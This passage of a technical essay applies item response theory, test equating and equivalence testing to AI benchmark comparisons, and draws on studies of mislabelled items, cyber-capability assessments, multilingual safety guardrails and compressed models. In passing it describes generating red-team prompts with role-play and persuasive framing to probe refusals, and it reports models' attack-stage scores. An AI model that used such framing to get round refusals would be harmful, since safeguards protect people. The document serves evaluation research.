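Few benchmarks have a true ceiling of 100%, because some official answers are wrong and some questions have no single right answer. With a floor c and a ceiling d, the information formula becomes

I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / [(d − c)²P(1 − P)]

Suppose every item on the 500-item test has a ceiling of d = 0.98. At θ = 0 the standard error stays at about 0.06. At θ = 4 it rises from 0.60 to about 1.8, so the test barely distinguishes an excellent model from a good one.

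Comparing two models on the same items avoids some of this damage. If both give the correct answer to an item with a wrong key, both lose the point and the gap stays the same. The ranking can change when one model matches more wrong keys than the other. In the earlier example, B's expected lead was two items, so A would overtake it by matching three more wrong keys than B. A could do this by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote the keys, or by memorising the published answers.

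*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) argues that when the leading models are one percentage point apart at choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence, a few memorised labels could decide their order. It also describes a check for memorisation, in which people correct the labels and a model that had memorised the old ones should lose accuracy on the items that changed.

Land and Bikel found a possible case of such memorisation. To detect wrong answer keys, they looked for items that a ceiling of 0 fitted better than a ceiling of 1. A strong language model reviewed several other models' judgements and classed 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled. One high-scoring reward model (a model that grades other models' answers) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Either contamination or tuning the model too closely to the benchmark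 would explain this.

Correcting a benchmark's errors can change its results a lot or only a little. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reran 16 agents on part of BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, before and after correcting its errors. Relative changes in the agents' scores ranged from −7% to +31%. One agent rose from 14th place to 5th, and two of the previous leaders fell in the ranking.

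*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found a smaller effect on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are hard to classify. Rescoring about half of the benchmark against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.2. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. A one-point shift would not matter between models ten points apart, but it could reverse the order of two that are nearly tied.

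Faulty questions can be hard to distinguish from ones that are merely too difficult. Zhou and colleagues estimated low ceilings for many GPQA Diamond questions and attributed them mainly to flawed question design. But GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% on the benchmark in CAISI's assessment. Unless it memorised wrong answers from the key or guessed well, no more than about one question in twenty can be unanswerable, and many of the questions that seemed flawed were probably just too hard for the earlier models.

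### Items too hard for every model

Without guessing, the formula is symmetrical, so on the 500-item test a model at θ = −4 has the same standard error as one at θ = 4, about 0.60. With four-option questions, the standard error at θ = −4 rises to about 7, because lucky guesses far outnumber the few real successes. Two models that both score near 25% on such a test may therefore have very different abilities.

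Models can rarely guess their way through difficult agent tasks, but they often score zero on them. Two models that complete no attack get the same score, even if one fails at the start and the other at the last step. If both then improve by the same amount, the second may become dangerous while the first does not.

Partial credit helps a benchmark distinguish between models that never complete an attack. ExploitBench has 16 flags that mark stages of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes on the target (arbitrary code execution). Each flag acts like a test item with its own difficulty. However, the average score then mixes easy stages with the one that matters most.

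Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 provided a clear case in July 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI describe it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. If every task offered the same flags, a model that captured all of them on 13 tasks and none on the other 28 would also score 32%. An evaluator would need the counts for each stage to tell these two models apart.

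An average can also hide a success. The same assessment included "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, but its average, step 17, suggests only that it usually stopped about halfway. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two best completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

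UK AISI and CAISI also combined results across benchmarks to estimate each model's overall cyber ability. Kimi K3's estimate has a wider confidence interval than the others because it uses only ExploitBench results.

### Choosing and generating harder items

Keeping only the items that current models fail is a simple way to make a test harder, but it also collects faulty items, since models keep "failing" questions whose official answers are wrong. Guo measured this effect in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using labels that people had since checked. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images and for 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

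Only 11% of those images were the kind a test designer would want, with a correct label, a single object and nothing that any classifier named correctly. These figures come from image classification, and a set of questions with fewer wrong answer keys would have fewer of them among the failures. Human checking can also remove many errors. ImageNet-A contains images that a classifier got wrong and that people then selected as clear, and about 10% of its labels were wrong.

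Adaptive testing instead chooses whichever item is most informative at the model's estimated ability. It starts with a provisional estimate and updates it after each answer, so a pass leads to a harder item and a failure to an easier one. Hofmann and colleagues applied this method, which they call Fluid Benchmarking, to successive versions of six language models during training.

One measure of the results was how well a model's estimated rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same capability. With ten items per benchmark, adaptive selection cut the average error in rank from 20.0 places, with random items and ordinary accuracy, to 10.1. With 500 items, it cut the error only from 9.1 to 8.3. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, ordinary accuracy levelled off late in one model's training, while the ability estimate from adaptive testing kept rising.

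Selecting the most informative items may be especially useful for comparing strong models. Zhou and colleagues ranked the seven stronger models in their study on all the items, then on the 1,000 most informative ones, and compared each ranking with one based on human votes. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.24 to 0.90, which means that the number of model pairs ordered as the voters ordered them rose from about 13 of 21 to 20. But seven models are few, and human preference is a doubtful guide to performance in rare or dangerous situations.

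Adaptive selection can't supply difficulty that the item pool lacks. On the 500-item test, every item has b = 0, so adaptive selection would have no better-matched items to choose. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that items no model solved when they fitted the difficulties all get effectively the same maximum difficulty value. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones soon reaches these items, and their fitted values don't show which are harder.

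Some of these unsolved items may also have wrong answer keys. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests on MMLU, adaptive selection chose 0.01 mislabelled items per 100 selected, compared with 0.75 for random selection. But those tests used models within the range of the earlier ones. Guo's results suggest that adaptive selection would protect less well against wrong keys for a model beyond that range, because wrong keys are most common among the items that every earlier model failed.

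Wang and colleagues address the shortage of hard items by generating new ones. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, searches for prompts that a model passes about half the time, because these are the most informative. It covers four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and following instructions under constraints. A search program combines a basic request with features that make it harder, such as a role-play or a persuasive argument. It uses more of them when the model passes too easily and fewer when it fails too often.

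Nine reference models then attempt each new prompt 40 times to place its difficulty on the same scale as the existing items. This worked well for models similar to the reference models. When the researchers left out one of the nine and estimated its ability using item difficulties calculated from the other eight, the estimate moved by at most 0.08.

Results were much less stable outside the reference models' range of ability. On refusing harmful requests, that range was −0.76 to 1.05. For a new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, a short adaptive test gave an estimate of 4.91 and the full set of existing items gave 3.60. After the researchers added 47 new prompts, the estimates were 3.12 and 3.28. The stated standard errors for the last two estimates are below 0.05, but they were calculated as if the prompt difficulties were exactly right.

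That assumption is weak here because even the best reference model would pass a prompt matched to a model at θ = 3.2 only about 10% of the time, so the reference models used to calibrate the test provide little information about the prompt's difficulty. Reference models closer in ability to the new model would help. Wang and colleagues also note that language models write and judge many of the prompts, so any systematic bias in those models affects the scale.

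Both methods estimate θ well when the items and calibrating models suit the model under test, but both avoid items that the model almost always passes. If a model refuses a plain request for help with a nerve agent 9,999 times in 10,000, an adaptive test will not select that request. An evaluator who wants to know whether another model refuses it equally reliably must test that model on the request directly or assume that a single ability also accounts for this refusal.

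### A tie on a well-targeted test

A tie is more informative when the benchmark still has plenty of items near and above the models' ability. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 250 tasks that required finding and repairing security flaws in real software. Each agent attempted every task four times. The top four agents, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, passed between 64.2% and 67.1% of attempts.

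In a fitted Rasch model, the ability intervals of the four leading agents overlapped. For 66 of the 250 tasks, the estimated difficulty was above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent would be expected to pass each of them less than half the time. Refitting the model to resampled data gave counts from 48 to 78. A new agent that was clearly better than these four could therefore still score higher.

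Twenty of the tasks went unsolved by any agent, but all of them have a solution, because the researchers accepted a task only if a reference repair passed its checks. Some tasks may look harder than they are, because an attempt counted as a failure if a safety filter blocked it. The estimated difficulties can therefore reflect refusals as well as lack of skill.

This tie is better evidence of equal ability than the one on GPQA Diamond, because the leaders attempted many tasks that they could easily have either passed or failed. It supports predicting similar average success on somewhat harder repairs of the same kind. Under a Rasch model, agents of equal ability should also have mixed results on about the same number of tasks. But GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. Opus 5.5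 therefore gained more from retries, solving 79.2% of tasks at least once, compared with 72.8% for Astra.

Opus 5.5 also solved 33 tasks that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never solved. Each of the four leaders had or shared the best score in at least one of ten classes of security weakness, but each class contains only 17 to 40 tasks, so chance could account for many of these leads. The benchmark also covers only 183 of the 956 active weaknesses in the standard catalogue. The tie is weaker evidence for predictions about the rest, particularly those that call for different skills.

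## Putting scores from different tests on one scale

People also call two models equal based on scores from different tests, for example when a new model's score on this year's benchmark matches an older model's score on last year's. Suppose every item on test X has difficulty 0, every item on test Y has difficulty 2, and all have a discrimination of 1. A model with θ = 2 would score 88% on X and 50% on Y, and a model with θ = 4 would score 98% on X and 88% on Y. A score of 88% on Y therefore corresponds to 98% on X. Adding a fixed number of points to Y scores would not convert them to X scores, because the gap between the tests is 38 points for the weaker model and 10 for the stronger one.

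### The requirements of equating

Any conversion between scores on two tests is a link, and equating is the strictest kind. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, and the standard textbook by Kolen and Brennan both reserve the term for alternate forms of one test that differ unintentionally in difficulty. After equating, either score can replace the other for any purpose. The usual list of five requirements for equating comes from the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland, and four of them were already in Frederic Lord's work.

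The first requirement is that both tests measure the same construct (ability or trait). The second is equal reliability. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and a model's true level is 65%. The model passes less than 1% of the time on a test with a standard error of 2 points, but 16% of the time on an equally difficult test with a standard error of 5 points. Lord's equity requirement largely implies equal reliability, although his list doesn't include it and *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* treats it as more of a convenience.

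Equity means that, after conversion, it is "a matter of indifference to each examinee" which test they take. Symmetry means that converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score. The conversion must also be the same in every population of test-takers. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, note that this requirement may fail when two tests are not equatable, and propose measuring how much the conversions differ between subgroups.

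Lord concluded from these requirements that, strictly, nobody can equate observed scores on tests of different difficulty. Cook and Eignor (2025) explain why in *IRT Equating Methods*, a teaching module first published in 1991. If two tests differ in difficulty, floor and ceiling effects make the relation between their scores curved, and the tests are then unlikely to be equally reliable for everyone. In the example above, an item on Y gives about six times as much information about a model with θ = 4 as an item on X does. Examiners still equate scores when the difference in difficulty is small, but Cook and Eignor warn that no method works adequately when tests differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. AI benchmarks often differ this much, since designers usually make a successor harder on purpose.

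### Weaker links

When a pair of tests fails these requirements, a weaker link may still be useful. Terminology varies, but the main types are as follows.

| Link | Typical case | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two forms built to the same plan | Using either score in place of the other |
| Calibration | The same ability, tested at different difficulty or precision | Ability estimates on one scale, with unequal errors |
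| Concordance | Similar but not identical abilities | A table of scores with the same rank in one population |
| Projection | Any two measures taken by the same test-takers | Predicting one from the other, with an error |
| Moderation | Different abilities, matched by judgement or by score distributions | A rough correspondence for a particular purpose |

The calculations are of two kinds. Alignment, used for concordance, matches the two score distributions. In its simplest form it matches their means (μ) and standard deviations (σ):

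y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Prediction, used for projection, also multiplies the slope by the correlation between the tests, ρ:

y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Suppose scores on tests X and Y both have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and correlate at 0.8. Alignment converts 80 on X to 80 on Y, and back to 80. But models that score 80 on X average only 76 on Y, and models that score 76 on Y average about 73 on X. Prediction is symmetric only when the correlation is perfect, and it then gives the same results as alignment. A concordance table that lists 80 beside 80 matches ranks correctly, but anyone who uses it to predict scores will expect too much of the high scorers.

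### Common items and common test-takers

An analyst can separate the difficulty of a test from the ability of those who took it only if the two datasets share something, such as a set of common items, called an anchor. Cook and Eignor recommend that the anchor be at least a fifth as long as the test and resemble it in content and statistical properties.

In a small example, two groups take different tests that share 20 items, and an analyst fits each dataset separately, setting each group's average ability to zero. The shared items have an average difficulty of 0.76 in the first fit and 0.43 in the second. Because the items are the same, the second group's average ability must be 0.33 higher. Under the Rasch model, adding 0.33 to every ability and difficulty from the second fit puts them on the first scale.

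In the two-parameter model the unit can differ as well as the zero. The standard deviations of the shared difficulties are 1.06 and 0.97, so the slope is 1.06 / 0.97 = 1.09 and the intercept is 0.76 − 1.09 × 0.43 = 0.29. The conversion is

θ (first scale) = 1.09 × θ (second scale) + 0.29

and the analyst divides each discrimination by 1.09. For a model with θ = 0.5, the two methods give almost the same answer, 0.83 and 0.84. With θ = 3 they give 3.33 and 3.56, which changes the predicted odds of success on a hard item by about a quarter. Errors in a link are smallest near the middle of the anchor's range and grow towards the extremes, where the strongest models are.

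Shared test-takers can link two tests in the same way that shared items do. Examiners can rarely persuade people to sit two full exams, but someone evaluating AI models can give both tests to the same models and pay only for the computing.

Sometimes two datasets share neither items nor test-takers, and analysts use background information such as school grades instead. They must assume that people with the same background would have the same distribution of scores in either group. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) simulates a case where this assumption fails because the background variable is itself a score from tests of unequal difficulty. The equated scores were biased, and converting the background scores to a common scale first reduced the bias. An analyst who matched AI models on scores that each developer had obtained with its own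 prompts would have a similar problem.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, links 41 benchmarks through the models they share and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It resembles the two-parameter IRT model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

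score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The researchers fitted all three sets of values by minimising the squared differences between predicted and reported scores, with a penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale's zero and unit, they set D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense reasoning. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models add little information about the links between benchmarks.

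In their results, o3 and Grok 4 tie at C = 2.51, so the formula predicts the same score for both models on every benchmark in the index. Their actual scores can differ, and they need not have been tested on the same benchmarks. The predictions were fairly good on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where R² averaged 0.81. But the errors followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A Claude model and a Gemini model with equal index values may therefore differ on both benchmarks, in opposite directions.

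The estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Few models have done well on the newest ones, so most scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. None of the benchmarks in their list tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists attacks.

### CAISI's scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's scale uses results on individual tasks. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) fitted the Rasch model to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI reports ability in Elo points, as in chess. A 200-point gap multiplies the odds of solving any given task by about three, and a 400-point gap by about ten.

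DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out that much earlier.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was instead roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included tests that were not public, so its comparison is less open to selection and contamination. Still, "level with GPT-5" holds for one mix of domains, and a buyer who only needs mathematics would want a different one.

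A model with a higher overall score can still do worse in one subject, such as mathematics. Opus 4.6 scored 999 overall, which should give it about three times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of success on every task. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored one to five points higher on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. Opus 4.6 scored higher on the other five tests, with a 17-point lead on a set of abstract puzzles.

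GPT-5.4 mini, at 749, came closest to tying with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 95% intervals are ±28 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and ±46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so if the errors are independent, the gap is 51 ± 54 points. The data are compatible with equal odds, but also with DeepSeek V4 Pro having 1.8 times the odds of GPT-5.4 mini. The two models scored within seven points of each other on all eight tests for which CAISI lists both, which supports a general tie better than the index alone does. The hacking test, on which both have 32%, is weaker evidence than the other seven because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of it and estimated the rest with the statistical model.

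### Sparse overlap and uncertain links

CAISI runs its own tests, but many comparisons depend on whatever scores developers publish. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected such scores for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, and only 10.3% of the cells in the table had an entry. Two models in such a table may share no benchmark at all. A finding that they are equal then depends on comparisons through a chain of other models, and each step adds error. Three steps with independent standard errors of 0.15 on the ability scale give a combined standard error of 0.26. That calculation also assumes that the gaps in the table are random. If developers prefer to publish their better results, the estimates will be too high, and by different amounts for different developers.

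The choice of benchmarks adds another source of error. Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to the table, with the same scores. The copies added no information, but when all benchmarks had equal weight, they moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the average to 0.63 places. Discarding benchmarks would be a poor remedy, because the full set predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks better than a selection of ten.

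Even a direct link between two versions of one test can be uncertain. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026. That evidence included results from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. Seven systems had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's task set. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the versions was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A slope of 1 would mean that the versions differ only by a constant factor. With a slope of 1.21, if one system's task length is twice another's on version 1.0, it is about 2.3 times the other's on version 1.1.

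Costa also linked MMLU to MMLU-Pro, using six systems. The slope was 0.98 when he expressed the scores as log-odds, 1.31 as percentages and 1.98 as logarithms. The log-odds slope is consistent with a simple shift, which would have a slope of 1, but its interval of 0.79 to 1.16 also allows other slopes.

The slope of either link had to differ from 1 by about 25% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a difference of 10%, Costa estimates that an evaluator would need 31 common systems for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link. These figures assume the same noise and spread of scores as in the existing samples. Choosing systems that cover the old scale more widely would reduce the number needed. The slopes are also approximate because the method treats the old scores as free of error, which usually makes a slope look flatter than it is.

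An undetected 10% departure matters little for a system near the average of the linking sample. But if a system's task length is eight times that average, which is three doublings, the departure shifts its converted result by 0.3 doublings, or 23%. Two systems measured on different versions could appear tied only because of this error. If both were measured on the same version, the link doesn't affect whether they tie.

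### Items that behave differently between groups

A link also fails if some items show differential item functioning (DIF), which means they are easier for one group than for another of the same ability. To find these items, an analyst uses an anchor of stable items to put both groups on one scale, then compares each remaining item's difficulty in the two groups. If the whole anchor has shifted, the analyst will mistake that shift for a difference in ability.

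Translation gives a clear test, because the same models can take every version. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models two translated benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics problems) and Global MMLU. They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as the anchor. Compared with English, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the Global MMLU items changed difficulty significantly, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. Among those items, the chance of a correct answer moved by about 38 percentage points on average. The share of Global MMLU items that changed ranged from 21% to 69% depending on the language, and was highest for Swahili. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might show smaller shifts.

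These shifts make it unsafe to convert an English score into a Swahili one with a single formula. Two models with equal English scores will also have equal Swahili scores if the shift is the same for both, but they may not if the shift depends on the model.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, measured shifts of both kinds. They put 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 16 models at up to four sampling settings each, and fitted

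P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's safety in English, and b is the prompt's difficulty in English. The overall effect of the language is γ, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in that language (DIF). Both γ and τ are the same for every model, while δ is the change in one model's safety in that language. Two models with equal θ are therefore equally safe in English but can differ in Bengali if their values of δ differ.

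The language in which models were least safe varied largely by developer. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. All the Grok configurations were least safe in English, where they gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstood Bengali prompts, which could have led to harmless answers, seem to explain little of this gap. A check found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

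Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. A second set of prompts gave a similar share, 22 of 53, but those 22 included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Which model families are least safe in English therefore depends partly on the prompts, and a correction estimated for one family on one benchmark may not suit the same family on another.

Some of the prompt-specific shifts came from mistakes in the test, such as a translation that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ, so better translation would remove some extreme cases but leave most of the variation.

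### From a capability score to a tail outcome

A capability score and a rate of rare, harmful failures measure different constructs, so no method can equate them. Aligning their distributions would match scores to failure rates by rank, but it wouldn't show how a particular model will behave. At best, one can predict the failure rate from the score, with some error.

For two tied models the size of this error is easy to work out. Suppose the outcome varies across models with standard deviation σ and has a linear relation to capability, with correlation ρ. The predicted gap between two models of equal capability is zero. The actual gap has a standard deviation of

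√2 · σ · √(1 − ρ²)

if their errors are independent. For two models picked at random it is √2 · σ. With ρ = 0.5, a tie in capability therefore reduces the typical gap in the outcome by only 13%. If attack success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the standard deviation of the gap would fall from about 14 points to 12. Halving it would take a correlation of 0.87.

Capability estimates can predict some outcomes fairly well. Ho and colleagues used theirs to predict METR's task lengths. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, getting an R² of 0.85 on the logarithm of task length. But task length is itself a measure of capability. They also split the models at random, so models from the same developer could be in both groups, and the result may overstate how well the relation would predict a new developer's models.

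Zhang and colleagues tested this difference on unsafe answers. They measured AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen safe response as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC fell from 0.939 when they held out random results to 0.834 when they held out a whole model family. Looking up how often other models had answered the same prompt safely in the same language did better than that, at 0.863. Part of the drop probably comes from having no results from which to estimate the new family's own safety.

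An evaluator who wants to use equal capability scores to predict a tail outcome should therefore measure the error separately for each model family, by fitting the relation between scores and outcomes on the other families and comparing its predictions with that family's results. Zhang and colleagues had only five families, and five errors would be too few to estimate how wrong the prediction might be for a sixth. For a new family, the evaluator needs at least some direct tests of the outcome.

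## Equal totals with different errors

Two models with the same score on the same test may still fail different items. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem, which is that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained groups of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Some of these models were trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They were almost equally accurate on photographs like those in the training set, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that the training set did not include.

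*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect in language models compressed by quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Dutta and colleagues compared models quantized under six schemes with the originals on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they call flips.

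### Churn and cancellation

Churn is the share of items on which exactly one of two models is correct. When the two models are an original and its compressed version, churn is the same as the rate of flips. If u is the share of items that only model A passes and v is the share that only model B passes, then

churn = u + v

score difference = u − v

Two models tie when u and v are equal, whether both are small or large. If each model passes 95% of the items, their churn can be anything from 0 to 10%. At a churn of 6%, both models fail the same 2% of the items and each fails another 3% alone, so three-fifths of each model's errors are on items the other passes. When both scores are high, even a low churn can mean that most of the errors are different.

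Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities that a model gives to its best and second-best options. On MMLU, the gap for Llama2-70B averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, a model that originally answered 630 of 1,000 questions correctly would lose about 32 right answers and change about 49 wrong ones. If half of those 49 became correct, the score would fall by less than one point, although about 56 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

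Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured churn on a larger scale, using published item-level results for 1,707 comparisons. Each compared an original model with a compressed version on one task, and the models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0% and the median score difference was 2.2 points, a ratio of about five. When the ratio is calculated for each comparison, excluding ties, its median is 3.85. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models still differed on some items. In the tie with the most churn, on a 198-item test, the compressed version lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others.

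The ratio of five depends partly on test length. If two models are equally accurate, a longer test reduces the chance difference between their scores but leaves churn the same. With a churn of 12%, chance alone gives a median difference of about 2.3 points on 100 items and 0.7 points on 1,000. Churn would then be five times the difference on the short test and 16 times on the long one. Exact ties are also more common on short tests, and Singh notes that many of the tests in the collection were small.

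Disagreements between two models cancel most completely when the models have similar ability. Each disagreement is then as likely to favour one model as the other, so the score difference approaches zero however many disagreements there are. When one model is clearly better, most disagreements favour it and show up in the score difference. A score difference is therefore least informative about item-level behaviour in the cases where people claim parity.

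Singh tested this with GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of compressing a model to 4 bits per weight. Someone choosing between such methods is comparing two versions of one model whose scores are closer to each other than to the original's. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh applied them to four models, tested the results on two benchmarks, and repeated everything with five different text samples. Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median ratio of churn to score difference was 12.7, compared with 3.85 in the published results. In five of the eight, which method scored higher depended on the text sample.

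Greater similarity probably doesn't explain the whole increase from 3.85 to 12.7. Singh averaged the score differences over the five samples, which reduces chance differences without reducing churn. The two figures also come from different kinds of data, and Singh warns against drawing a curve through them.

### The equivalence test

Churn determines how many items an evaluator needs to support a claim of parity. The standard method is two one-sided tests. The evaluator first declares an equivalence margin, m, then tests the hypothesis that model A is worse than model B by at least m and the hypothesis that it is better by at least m, each at the 5% level. If both tests reject their hypotheses, the evaluator can claim that the difference is smaller than m. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

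Each item contributes +1 to the difference if only A passes it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. When the models are equally accurate, the variance of these values is simply the churn, p_d. The standard error of the score difference on n items is then √(p_d / n), and Singh calculates the number of items needed as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)√p_d / m)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and the 0.842 is meant to give two equally accurate models an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. The formula does not include difficulty, so a hard benchmark may need fewer items than an easier one. At typical churn for compressed models, a margin of two points requires 2,164 items on MMLU (churn 14.0%) but 749 on the harder GPQA (churn 4.8%).

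One of Singh's comparisons shows how far a normal evaluation can fall short. Two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,000 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The GPTQ version scored 74.28% and the AWQ version 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. Averaged over the five samples, only the GPTQ version was right on 9.12% of the items and only the AWQ version on 8.54%, so churn was 17.66%. For a margin of two points, the formula gives

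n = (2.487 × √0.1766 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,730

With 1,000 items, the 90% interval from one pair of runs extends about 2.2 points on either side of the observed difference. This is more than the margin, so the test would have failed even if the two scores had been identical. Averaging over the five samples narrows the interval. Singh gives a 95% interval of −2.24 to +1.34 points for the average. The lower end of the 90% interval would be very close to −2, so the averaged result is borderline. Singh chose this example because it is easy to follow, and notes that it is the most extreme of the eight.

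Singh's formula underestimates the number of items needed. To pass, the observed difference must be far enough from both ends of the margin, and chance can push it too close to either end. With 0.842 in the formula, two equally accurate models pass only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires 1.282 instead, which increases the number of items in this example from 2,730 to about 3,780. If the models are not exactly equal in accuracy, the test needs even more items, because the true difference is closer to one end of the margin.

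Using the item-level results can also make a test much more precise. In the earlier example of two models that each pass 950 of 1,000 items, treating their errors as independent supported a margin of two points but not one. Independence would imply a churn of 9.5%. If the actual churn is 2%, the 90% interval is only about 0.7 points either way, and the models pass at a margin of one point. (Margins for very low failure rates are under "Failures too rare to count".)

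Published claims seldom include what readers need to run this test. Singh audited 17 statements that a compressed model performs as well as the original, taken from method papers, official model descriptions and software documentation, and excluded one that did not meet the audit's rules. None of the other 16 included a margin set in advance or item-level results for the tasks it covered. Ten used words such as "negligible", and the other six gave only the measured result.

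Five of the 16 claims reported too little for a numerical check. Of the remaining 11, ten had enough items for a two-point margin, assuming the churn of similar models. The eleventh used 1,838 items, fewer than the 2,010 Singh's formula required, but would have had enough if churn were slightly lower. These counts depend on the formula that gives only a 60% chance of passing, so they may somewhat overstate how many tests were long enough. Still, most tests had enough items, but the claims lacked a stated margin and data that others could check. Singh's 16 claims are not a random sample, so they don't show how common these omissions are elsewhere.

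### When churn is harmless

Some churn would occur even if two models were the same, because a model can give different answers when it repeats a test. Suppose that on a given item, model A passes with probability p and model B with probability q. The chance that exactly one of them passes is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The chance that two runs of model A disagree is 2p(1 − p), and for model B it is 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rerun rates from the churn leaves

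excess churn = average of (p − q)² over the items

Churn is the share of items on which two models get different results, and a model's rerun rate is the share on which its own result changes between runs. If churn is no higher than the average of the two rerun rates, the models have the same chance of passing every item, and their disagreements are noise. If churn is 20% and both rerun rates are 8%, the excess of 12 percentage points corresponds to a typical gap of about 35 percentage points between the models' chances of passing an item. An evaluator can calculate this gap by running each model twice.

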